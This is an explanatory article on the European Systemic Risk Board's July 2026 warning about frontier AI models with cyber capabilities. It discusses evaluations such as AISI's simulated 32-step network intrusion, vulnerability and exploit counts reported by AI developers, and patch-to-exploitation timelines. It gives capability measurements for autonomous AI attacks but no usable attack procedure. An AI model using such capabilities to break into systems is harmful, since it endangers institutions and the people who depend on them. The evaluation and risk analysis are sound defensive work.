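# The European Systemic Risk Board's July 2026 warning on advanced AI and financial stability

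## The European Systemic Risk Board and what it published in July 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that oversees the stability of the financial system as a whole. On 7 July 2026 it published a formal warning, the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), about the use of the most capable AI models in cyberattacks. The board is concerned that these models find software flaws and turn them into working attacks faster than banks and payment systems can repair the flaws. Attacks on many institutions at once could then disrupt finance across the EU and harm the wider economy. The warning deals only with cyber risk. The ESRB's July documents do not cover whether trading programs herd, whether AI companies' shares are overpriced, or how banks use AI to decide on loans.

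### Oversight of a whole system

The idea for the board came out of the 2008 financial crisis. A group of experts led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended a European body to monitor risk across the whole financial system, as the Council of the EU recalls in the preamble to the founding law. The EU then set up the ESRB in Frankfurt through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). Its task is "macro-prudential oversight", which means preventing or limiting systemic risk. The regulation defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the working of the internal market and the real economy of the EU or of one or more member states.

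The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest euro area banks, known as "significant institutions", and examines whether each has enough capital, sound controls and working backups. The ESRB instead looks at what connects them. Suppose fifty banks buy the same payment software from one company. Each bank may pass its own inspection, but one fault in the software can still stop all fifty at once. The ESRB does not supervise banks and cannot give them orders. It addresses its notices to public authorities: the EU institutions, member states, supervisors, and the bodies responsible for winding up failing banks.

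The ESRB's decisions are made by its General Board, which meets in private at least four times a year. The President of the ECB chairs it, and Christine Lagarde signed the latest annual report as chair. Under EU rules, the General Board has 37 voting seats when the Union has 27 member states. The ECB's President and Vice-President hold two, and the governors of the national central banks hold 27, though some states may send another authority instead. The other eight go to a representative of the European Commission, the heads of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, three academics or other outside experts from the ESRB's scientific committee, and the chair of its technical committee. National supervisors and the head of the ECB's supervisory arm attend without a vote. No member may hold a post in the financial industry or in a national government.

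This is a board of central bankers and financial regulators. On what AI models can do, it relied on tests and reports from outside.

### The warning, the note and the press release

The General Board adopted the warning on 25 June 2026 as ESRB/2026/3. The ESRB published it on 7 July, and the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette, printed it on 16 July. The document is six pages long, with twenty introductory paragraphs (recitals), the warning itself and a list of definitions.

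The analysis behind the warning is in a 22-page note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). People usually mean this note when they refer to "the report". The ESRB calls it both a note and a report, and the law firm CMS also calls it a report in its notice *ESRB: Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models*. The note has no legal force. Its data stop at 1 June 2026, so it does not cover the cyberattacks of the following autumn. In the warning, the ESRB says the note was "published in June 2026", but the cover is dated July.

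The third document is a press release of 7 July, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It summarises the other two and adds a call for the EU to build its own capacity in the field. On the same day, the ECB, acting as a bank supervisor, issued a separate letter to the chief executives of significant institutions, with its own deadline.

### What a warning obliges authorities to do

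Under EU law, the ESRB can issue warnings to alert authorities to significant systemic risks and recommendations to propose remedial action. Under Article 16, a recommendation must include a timeline for the response.

Warnings and recommendations differ legally because Article 17 applies only to recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done in response, and must justify any inaction. The ESRB calls this the "act or explain" procedure on its page *Annual reports*. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may then invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding. Article 17 does not require authorities to report their response to Warning ESRB/2026/3 or to explain why they did not act on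 it.

A simple majority of the voting members present can adopt a warning, but a recommendation, which carries more weight, needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Publishing either one also takes two-thirds, and under Article 18 the board must first inform the Council early enough for it to react. Publication of the July warning therefore had broad support on the General Board. Article 18 also lets the addressees of a public warning publish their own views in reply. CMS notes that the three EU supervisory authorities issued a press release supporting the warning.

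A warning still carries more weight than a press statement. Under Article 3, the ESRB's tasks include monitoring the follow-up to its warnings, and in this one it undertook to reassess the matter every quarter and consider other actions when needed. A recommendation would be the obvious next step. Much of the warning's force comes from the General Board's membership, because many members run the authorities that would have to act on it.

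### From "elevated" to "severe"

The ESRB grades risks on a three-colour scale. According to its annual report for 2025, yellow stands for systemic risk, orange for elevated systemic risk and red for severe systemic risk, the highest grade. In March 2026 the board gave the highest grade to two risks, a disorderly fall in markets and financial stress among companies and households.

In the *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting* (2026), on the meeting of 24 March, the ESRB rated the risk of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure "elevated", one grade below "severe". It cited geopolitical tensions and did not mention AI. In the *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), published on 2 July, it said that cyber risk "has become severe" and pointed to the capabilities of frontier AI models. Economic and market risks had meanwhile eased, and the board's overall assessment of financial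 stability risk remained "elevated".

The board raised the rating because of what attackers might now be able to do, and cited no record of damage. In the annual report, the ESRB wrote that 24% of significant institutions had at least one major cyber incident in 2025 but none had a critical one, and it described the sector's resilience as stable. It also wrote that AI with cyber skills "might reach an inflection point" and suddenly change the threat. By June it believed that this had happened. The rating is a judgement, and the board gave no probability with it.

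On 4 December 2026 the Greek news site iefimerida reported that the ESRB had again signalled danger to financial stability. *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026), "Danger of a triple shock for the European financial system", named cyberattacks and AI as sources of the danger.

### The basic terms, from one flaw in a bank's software

Suppose a bank's customers send payments through a web portal containing a component that thousands of other companies also use. The component mishandles one kind of overlong message, so anyone who sends one can run commands on the bank's server. This flaw is a vulnerability. It is called a zero-day while the component's maker doesn't know about it, and during that time no fix exists.

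A program that sends the message and takes over the server is an exploit. The ESRB uses the word for any tool, technique or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability to break into, alter or disrupt a system. The next step is weaponisation, in which an attacker adapts the exploit for use at scale, say against every bank with the same component, or fits it to the systems of one chosen bank. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. The bank then has to test and install the patch, and the portal remains open to attack until it does. The defensive time buffer is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in attacks, when defenders can patch.

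How much this matters depends on what the server does. Sending payments is a "critical or important function" because its failure would materially harm the bank's finances or the continuity of its services. The ESRB takes this term from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which requires financial institutions to identify and manage the risks in their technology. Operational resilience is the ability to keep important services running through technical failures and attacks. Institutions can check it through threat-led testing, in which hired testers attack their live systems as real attackers would.

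Other companies are involved in the same payment. The cloud firm that hosts the portal is a third-party provider. The systems that transfer the money to another bank are financial market infrastructure, a term that also covers systems that clear and settle securities trades. In the note, the ESRB regards this infrastructure as particularly exposed because little else can replace it when it stops working.

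The ESRB defines a frontier AI model as an advanced general-purpose AI model "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". The definition sets no threshold of size or computing power. A model that a bank uses to score loans would qualify only if it could also give real help in attacking or defending computer systems. When the ESRB wrote the note, companies had publicly announced two such models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it used them as examples of a class that it expected to grow. The EU's AI Act has a similarly named category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", but there "systemic risk" covers many kinds of large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or safety, and has no special connection with finance.

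The ESRB also separates two words that look almost alike. Suppose that in one month unconnected gangs break into a dozen banks through the flawed component. Each bank loses money and some hours of service, then recovers, and payments across Europe still go through. In the note the ESRB calls this a systematic risk: attackers hit many institutions independently, and the system as a whole still works. The risk becomes systemic when the attacks harm the institutions collectively and impair what the financial system can do, for instance when a settlement system stops and companies cannot pay wages. (Finance textbooks use "systematic risk" for something else, the market-wide risk that an investor cannot diversify away.)

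The ESRB does not say how many banks or hours it takes for one to turn into the other, but it explains why it thinks the two are now closer. Stability has so far depended on attacks rarely succeeding, seldom overlapping and being expensive to coordinate. Cheap automated attacks weaken each of these protections.

### The argument in brief

The ESRB expects attackers to benefit from frontier AI before defenders do. Frontier models let people with modest skills and budgets do work that used to require specialists, and attackers can use a model as soon as they have access to it. Defenders have to keep services running, test every change, wait for suppliers and work with old systems that weren't designed for security. The note describes the result as a "decisive short to medium-term advantage for attackers". Defenders will probably benefit more in the end, because they can use the same models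 to find flaws in their systems and fix them. In its warning, the ESRB expects these benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years and calls the time until then a transitional period.

The second half of this forecast has less support than the first. In the note, the ESRB supports it by saying that earlier technological shifts went the same way, but gives no date or measurement. The note is also more definite than the warning. In the note, the ESRB writes that the new models already amount to a "structural increase" in systemic cyber risk, while in the warning it writes that a permanent increase "could result" if the dangers materialise at many institutions simultaneously. A permanent increase is consistent with a transitional period only if the risk falls after the worst years but stays above its old level, which the ESRB does not spell out.

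The ESRB writes in both documents that no fully effective mitigation framework exists for this increase. Finance does have some defences, since DORA applies and financial authorities already have an EU framework for coordinating their response to a major cyber incident. But a bank cannot repair a component that somebody else wrote. In the ESRB's view, effective mitigation would need AI providers, software makers, security firms, the maintainers of open source code, financial institutions and authorities to work together, and it found no single framework sufficient.

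The ESRB expects operational resilience to weaken in four areas:

- Time: institutions have to patch complex systems quickly without breaking them, while the defensive time buffer collapses.
- The capability of defenders: institutions need to test their own systems with the help of frontier AI models, and to detect and stop attackers who use such models.
- Concentration: the sector depends on a few AI providers, which themselves depend on cloud companies, open source components and other widely used software.
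- The capability of authorities: supervisors have to adjust their expectations, stress tests and crisis preparations as the models improve, so that an operational failure does not grow into wider instability.

A bank may also not know everywhere that AI runs in its business, because it can be part of customer interfaces, internal software agents, business processes and suppliers' products.

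## The UK cyber test behind the ESRB's claims about AI models

The ESRB gives one set of measurements for what frontier AI models can do in a cyberattack. They come from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. In the note, the ESRB writes that the latest models can complete every step on a constant budget, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average. An appendix reprints the graph behind this comparison from AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (13 May 2026). Elsewhere the ESRB mostly writes about what the models can "reportedly" do, so its claims about their abilities depend heavily on this one test.

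### How the test works

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones as a practice network of about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections. The attacker has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps and involves mapping the network, obtaining login details and moving from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the test data and describes the set-up of the runs, groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

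AISI connects the model to a simple program that carries out its commands, supplies a common set of security tools, and starts it with access to the network. The model then works alone until it finishes or uses up its budget. A full run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the program condenses the earlier work along the way. AISI repeats the exercise from the beginning, ten times for most of the newer models, and averages the number of steps completed.

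No model finished the attack until April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model had finished it in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By 13 May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

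The ESRB's comparison therefore mixes two measures. "All steps" describes the best runs of the newest models, while 34% is an average over the runs of older ones. On average, the late-2025 models completed about 11 of the 32 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The average doubled within months but was still ten steps short of the full test. The best runs also matter, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

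### How much the results vary

Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the whole explanation for the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds three times in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds six times, so the ranges overlap widely. AISI's second practice network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of real improvement. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

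The older models' averages are even less reliable, because AISI ran Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 only five times each on the full budget, compared with fifteen times each on small budgets. A shaded band on the graph shows the range from the worst run to the best at every budget level. The ESRB reprints the band in its appendix but doesn't mention it in the text.

### What the horizontal axis says about cost

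The graph's horizontal axis shows how many tokens the model has used, which is a measure of how much work it has done. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a model reads and writes everything as tokens. Developers charge by the token, so multiplying the number of tokens by the price gives the cost of that work. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens.

AISI calculated in July that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of that length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. The ESRB's "constant budget" is therefore a fixed number of tokens, which can cost about seventy times as much with one model as with another.

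Failed runs also cost money, so Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $85 and the model succeeds three times in ten, each success costs about $283. At six in ten, each costs about $142. A model with a higher price per token would raise both figures in proportion. Even so, these costs are small compared with the cost of 20 hours of a specialist's time, which supports the ESRB's point that frontier models lower the price of a complex attack. The figures exclude the cost of getting into the network.

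A test with a small token budget can also understate what a model can do. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a roughly logarithmic pattern on its shorter cyber tasks, in which each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 20 million and the five after that another 40 million. The newest models were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI expects Mythos Preview to do better with more, so its scores are a lower bound on what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could achieve with it.

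### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated company has no security staff watching for intruders and no software that blocks them, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real network. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain. From the April results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The ESRB describes the test without mentioning that the simulated company has no defenders.

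The lack of active defenders in the test matters a great deal for banks, because a significant institution has people and software monitoring its network. They would have many chances to detect an intruder that took 32 steps without trying to stay hidden. The simulation is probably much closer to the network of a small supplier with little monitoring. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, similarly recommends testing in environments with active defenders. In May AISI was building tougher ranges that would include them, but the ranges it used in July still had none.

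The test also helps clarify the note's statement that frontier models can carry out "fully automated" attacks. The ESRB explains in a footnote that this does not make the entire attack chain autonomous. AI agents can work within a pipeline that runs without human intervention. In The Last Ones, people chose the target, supplied the tools and access, and told the model what to achieve. The model then did the rest without help. An attacker would have to make the same preparations, though some only once.

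### How fast the skill is growing

The May post is mainly about another measurement, which the ESRB did not use. AISI has a collection of shorter cyber tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a human expert. It uses a model's results to calculate a "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

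In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. METR, a non-profit that measures AI on the wider field of software tasks, found a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

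AISI lists several weaknesses in these estimates. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so they can no longer show where its limit lies. The measured speed of progress also depends partly on the token budget, though every version of the measurement shows an upward trend. The main estimates allow 2.5 million tokens a task. With 50 million, AISI found that the horizon of the best models rises from roughly two hours to 14, and the trend over the past year becomes about 60% steeper.

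### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

AISI tests models on networks that it built itself. For flaws in real software, the evidence comes mostly from the developers and their partners.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations. On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, the oldest of which was 27 years old. They also counted thousands of other flaws they believed were of high or critical severity. Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The models differed more in their ability to write exploits. In a repeated experiment on Firefox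 flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Anthropic hired outside specialists to check a sample of 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic sent them the most severe findings first, so the sample may not represent the thousands that nobody had yet reviewed. By 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, which Anthropic and about 50 partners had found.

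In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts that Mythos finds many flaws, some of them dangerous, but says it is "just not true" that it is better at this than other models. He also finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is sound, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has published digital fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders can later confirm it had them at the time, but for now most of the count rests on Anthropic's own account.

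Some of the partners' results are easier to trust. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos Preview to check one version of the browser and patched 271 flaws. That was more than ten times as many as a comparable check with an earlier Claude model had produced. Mozilla knows its own code and has little reason to patch flaws that aren't there. The internet company Cloudflare counted roughly 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

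AISI's test gives some support to Schneier's doubt that Mythos is special. GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview, and ten attempts are too few to show that it is worse than the second. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, also reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. For the ESRB, though, the risk is greater if two developers have this capability than if only one does.

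The other model named in the ESRB's note is GPT-5.5-Cyber, but AISI's May result is for GPT-5.5. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview on 7 May. It explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. AISI's result is therefore a fair guide to the preview's capability, and the preview was the only version of GPT-5.5-Cyber available when the ESRB's data stopped on 1 June.

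OpenAI's own figures for flaws found and fixed cover a wider set of tools. *Daybreak* (2026), which OpenAI published on 22 June, reports that the company's code-checking product had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed.

In another footnote, the ESRB concedes that data on real-world use of these models are limited, but calls the available evidence "broadly consistent and corroborative". That consistency is weaker evidence because so many of the reports come from one developer and the partners it chose. The AISI results are independent of the developers, but they measure something narrower.

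### Whether specialised training would go further

The ESRB writes that developers trained these models to produce good code, and that finding weaknesses was not the main aim. It concludes that models deliberately trained to look for weaknesses could "presumably" do even better, and that similar or superior models will probably arrive soon.

The first premise comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, because a programmer who understands code well enough to repair a flaw can also spot one. It doesn't follow that special training would add much, since if the skills come mostly from general ability, a specialist model might be only a little better than a general one.

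OpenAI has since supplied something close to a test. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on 22 June, was meant to be more capable as well as more permissive. In OpenAI's own tests it beat GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks that the company reported:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software | 63.1% | 69.8% |
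| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The score rose modestly on the first two and by half on the third. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals, because a model that declines a task cannot succeed at it.

The next specialist model had more mixed results. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on. The specialist was better at ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It was worse on a test that also grades the written report, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On a harder exploit test, the general model did best within the standard turn limit, but its lead shrank when OpenAI doubled the limit. OpenAI judged that the specialist training had not moved the model into the company's highest cyber-risk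 category. The ESRB was right that deliberate training helps, but so far it has helped on particular tasks, and general progress has mattered at least as much.

### Newer models

The second half of the forecast, that similar or better models would arrive soon, came true within weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. It scored 83.8% on CyberGym, just below GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

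In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released the model on 16 July, and AISI tested it with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had stronger results, but only three months earlier no model had completed the attack. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it outside the company's control.

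## Software flaws, patches and the time banks have to react

A bank can tolerate flawed software if it repairs each flaw before an attacker uses it. The ESRB's central argument is that frontier AI models take away the time for these repairs.

### How banks used to gain time

Serious flaws in commercial software used to be found fairly rarely, because finding one took highly skilled specialists a lot of work. The finder was often a security researcher, who told the software's maker privately and gave it time to write a patch before disclosing the flaw publicly. In its warning, the ESRB puts the usual deadline at 90 days. This is a convention, not a legal rule, and the researcher and the maker can agree on a different date.

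Attackers also needed time. The public material was often only a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible but isn't ready for use. Human experts then took days or weeks to build a weaponised exploit.

Banks used this time to decide which flaws to fix first and to test the patches. A bank rates each new flaw by its severity, how likely attackers are to exploit it and how much harm they could do in the bank's own systems. It lowers the rating if something else, such as a firewall, already limits the danger. It deals with the few worst flaws immediately and leaves the rest for later. The bank tests each patch before installing it, because a patch that clashes with other software can stop payments just as an attack can. Regulators require these tests. In the note, the ESRB accepts that they keep systems stable but also slow down the defence.

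### What frontier models change

AI models that search code cheaply increase the number of known flaws. Under current practice, a bank has to assess how urgently each flaw needs repair in the systems it affects, and whether the repair could itself cause problems. If many critical flaws are reported at once, the bank can fall behind on these assessments before it installs any patches.

Exploits also appear sooner. According to the warning, frontier models can produce a weaponised exploit in minutes or hours. The ESRB adds in the note that an exploit could go from first use to widespread automated use within hours, when this used to take weeks. The ESRB gives no measurements for these times.

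A patch can help attackers find the flaw it fixes, because comparing the old and new versions of the program shows where the flaw was. If the source code is secret, attackers have to work backwards from the finished program, a process called reverse engineering. The ESRB writes that even current models can consistently do this in very little time. Releasing a patch therefore increases the danger for banks that haven't yet installed it.

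The ESRB calls the result "unpatchable time windows". In such a window, a bank needs longer to test and install a fix than an attacker needs to produce an exploit. If both times start when the patch comes out, the bank's exposure is:

time to test and install − time to a working exploit

A bank might need ten days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 14 days to build an exploit, the bank finishes with four days to spare. If they need six hours, they can use the flaw against the bank for nine days and 18 hours. Even if the bank worked twice as fast, it would be exposed for almost five days. "Unpatchable" is a strong word for this, since the bank does eventually install the patch and can meanwhile block suspicious traffic or disconnect the system.

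### The four trade-offs

In the note, the ESRB expects banks to weigh four options, each with its own cost:

- They can patch quickly, and risk making their systems unstable.
- They can assess and test as thoroughly as before, and leave systems open to known flaws in the meantime.
- They can rank flaws by risk, and leave the less severe ones open for a long time, although attackers can sometimes chain several of these into a serious attack.
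- They can switch to a different approach, and risk fixing severe flaws too slowly. The ESRB does not say what this approach would be.

The teams that respond to break-ins face a similar overload. If more attacks succeed, a bank has more alarms than its staff can investigate. The bank can either accept that intruders will spend longer inside its systems or let software respond automatically. Software that disconnects a server at the first suspicious login may stop an intruder within seconds, but a false alarm on a payment server would stop payments.

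### A worked example

In this invented example, a bank receives 40 critical patches a month and can fully test 50, so it keeps up. If one in a thousand fully tested patches causes an outage, the bank can expect 0.04 outages a month (40 × 0.1%), or about one every two years.

Now 120 critical fixes arrive each month. If the bank fully tests each one before installing it, it installs 50 a month and its backlog grows by 70 a month, reaching 420 after six months. Clearing that backlog would then take more than eight months, even if no new fixes arrived.

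The bank could instead shorten its tests and install all 120. If one patch in a hundred then caused an outage, the expected number of outages would rise to 1.2 a month (120 × 1%), 30 times the old figure. The bank would be installing three times as many patches, and the shorter tests would make each one ten times as likely to cause an outage.

A mixed policy does better on outages. The bank gives short tests to the ten most urgent fixes and full tests to 50 others.

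| Critical fixes arriving each month | Testing | Installed each month | Expected outages a month | Backlog after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full | 40 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 120 | Full | 50 | 0.05 | 420 |
| 120 | Short | 120 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 120 | Short for 10, full for 50 | 60 | 0.15 | 360 |

The mixed policy leaves a large backlog, which is tolerable only if the bank has chosen the right ten. In the example, every outage also does the same damage, but a faulty update can do far more than usual, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

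### Patch volumes in 2026

The number of known flaws has risen as the ESRB expected. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one day a month, known as Patch Tuesday. Security journalist Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the average a year earlier at around 100 fixes a month. The June 2026 release had 200, not counting another 360 for browsers, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026). July's had more than 630, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026).

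Microsoft's September release had 974 fixes, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (2026). *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports a record 1,413 in October and 1,094 in November. By then the year's total had passed 5,100. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

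These counts overstate the work for a bank. Microsoft combines its fixes for each version of Windows in one monthly update, so a bank doesn't have to test hundreds of Windows patches separately. But the bank also can't install only the urgent fixes, and if the update breaks something, removing it reopens every flaw it closed.

The ESRB's argument depends on critical flaws in particular, and their number hasn't risen with the total. The Stack counted 121 critical flaws in September and Krebs counted 63 in November, though they may not rate flaws on the same scale.

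The strain is clearer at the organisations that banks rely on for information about flaws. The CVE list gives each publicly known flaw its own number, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details that help users judge how serious it is. New entries on the CVE list grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026).

Since 15 April 2026 the database's operator has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software used by the US government, and flaws in software it considers critical. It still lists all other flaws but doesn't schedule work on the extra details, so banks have less help in ranking them. The ESRB fears that banks, like the operator, will have to choose which flaws to deal with first. However, most of the growth in recorded flaws came before the frontier models of 2026.

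Software makers are also slow to respond to flaws found by AI. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that by 21 July makers had released patches for 27 of the 1,611 findings Anthropic had recorded in a public ledger, and that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. The true number of patches may be higher, because Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch in May. If the backlog is real, it weakens the old sequence at an earlier point than the ESRB emphasises, because banks cannot test patches that don't exist yet.

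### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google's threat researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attackers, on average, exploited the flaw before the patch was released. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also gives the −7-day figure and describes exploitation before a patch as routine.

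By this measure, the time buffer had disappeared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The ESRB presents the collapse as an effect of frontier models and does not mention the earlier decline. But the average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days used for months before anyone noticed can pull it far down, even though faster patching would not have helped against them.

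VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, uses a different measure: the time from a flaw's publication on the CVE list to the first evidence that someone has exploited it. Its report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), covers 495 flaws for which such evidence appeared in the first half of the year:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
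| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

The median time to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so attackers seem to have become faster. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. About 200 newly published flaws were exploited within 31 days, in line with the two previous years. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of exploited ones grew by only 10%.

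An 80-day median is much longer than hours, but it doesn't directly contradict the ESRB, because the ESRB is describing how fast an attacker with a frontier model could act, and developers restricted access to the strongest models for most of this period. Evidence also often appears well after the event. The figures do show that there had been no sudden, general collapse in these times by the end of June.

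Some evidence supports the claim that attackers learn from patches. Only one of the flaws Microsoft patched in November was already under attack when the fixes came out. Otto reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which tracks and publishes such flaws, did not take this as a sign of less exploitation. Childs thinks AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting new flaws in software whose source code is secret. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited several of Microsoft's May flaws within days of their publication, but neither this finding nor Childs's view shows that AI wrote the exploits.

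### The PHP flaws of October 2026

One case in October came close to the ESRB's description. PHP is a programming language used by most websites, including those built with WordPress and Drupal. On 20 October 2026, its maintainers announced that they would patch two critical flaws that could let an attacker take full control of a server, and they released the patches the next day. Nearly 70% of websites needed the update, according to Krebs (2026) in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*.

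*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after their release. The timing of the mass activity fits the idea that attackers learn about flaws from patches, but the public announcement had also drawn attention to these flaws. According to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), the security company watchTowr saw attackers trying out tools written with the help of AI.

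EU cybersecurity officials advised website owners who could not apply the fixes to take their sites offline, according to KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*, and hundreds of sites went offline. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or earlier, so website owners using those versions had to upgrade or find a patched copy elsewhere.

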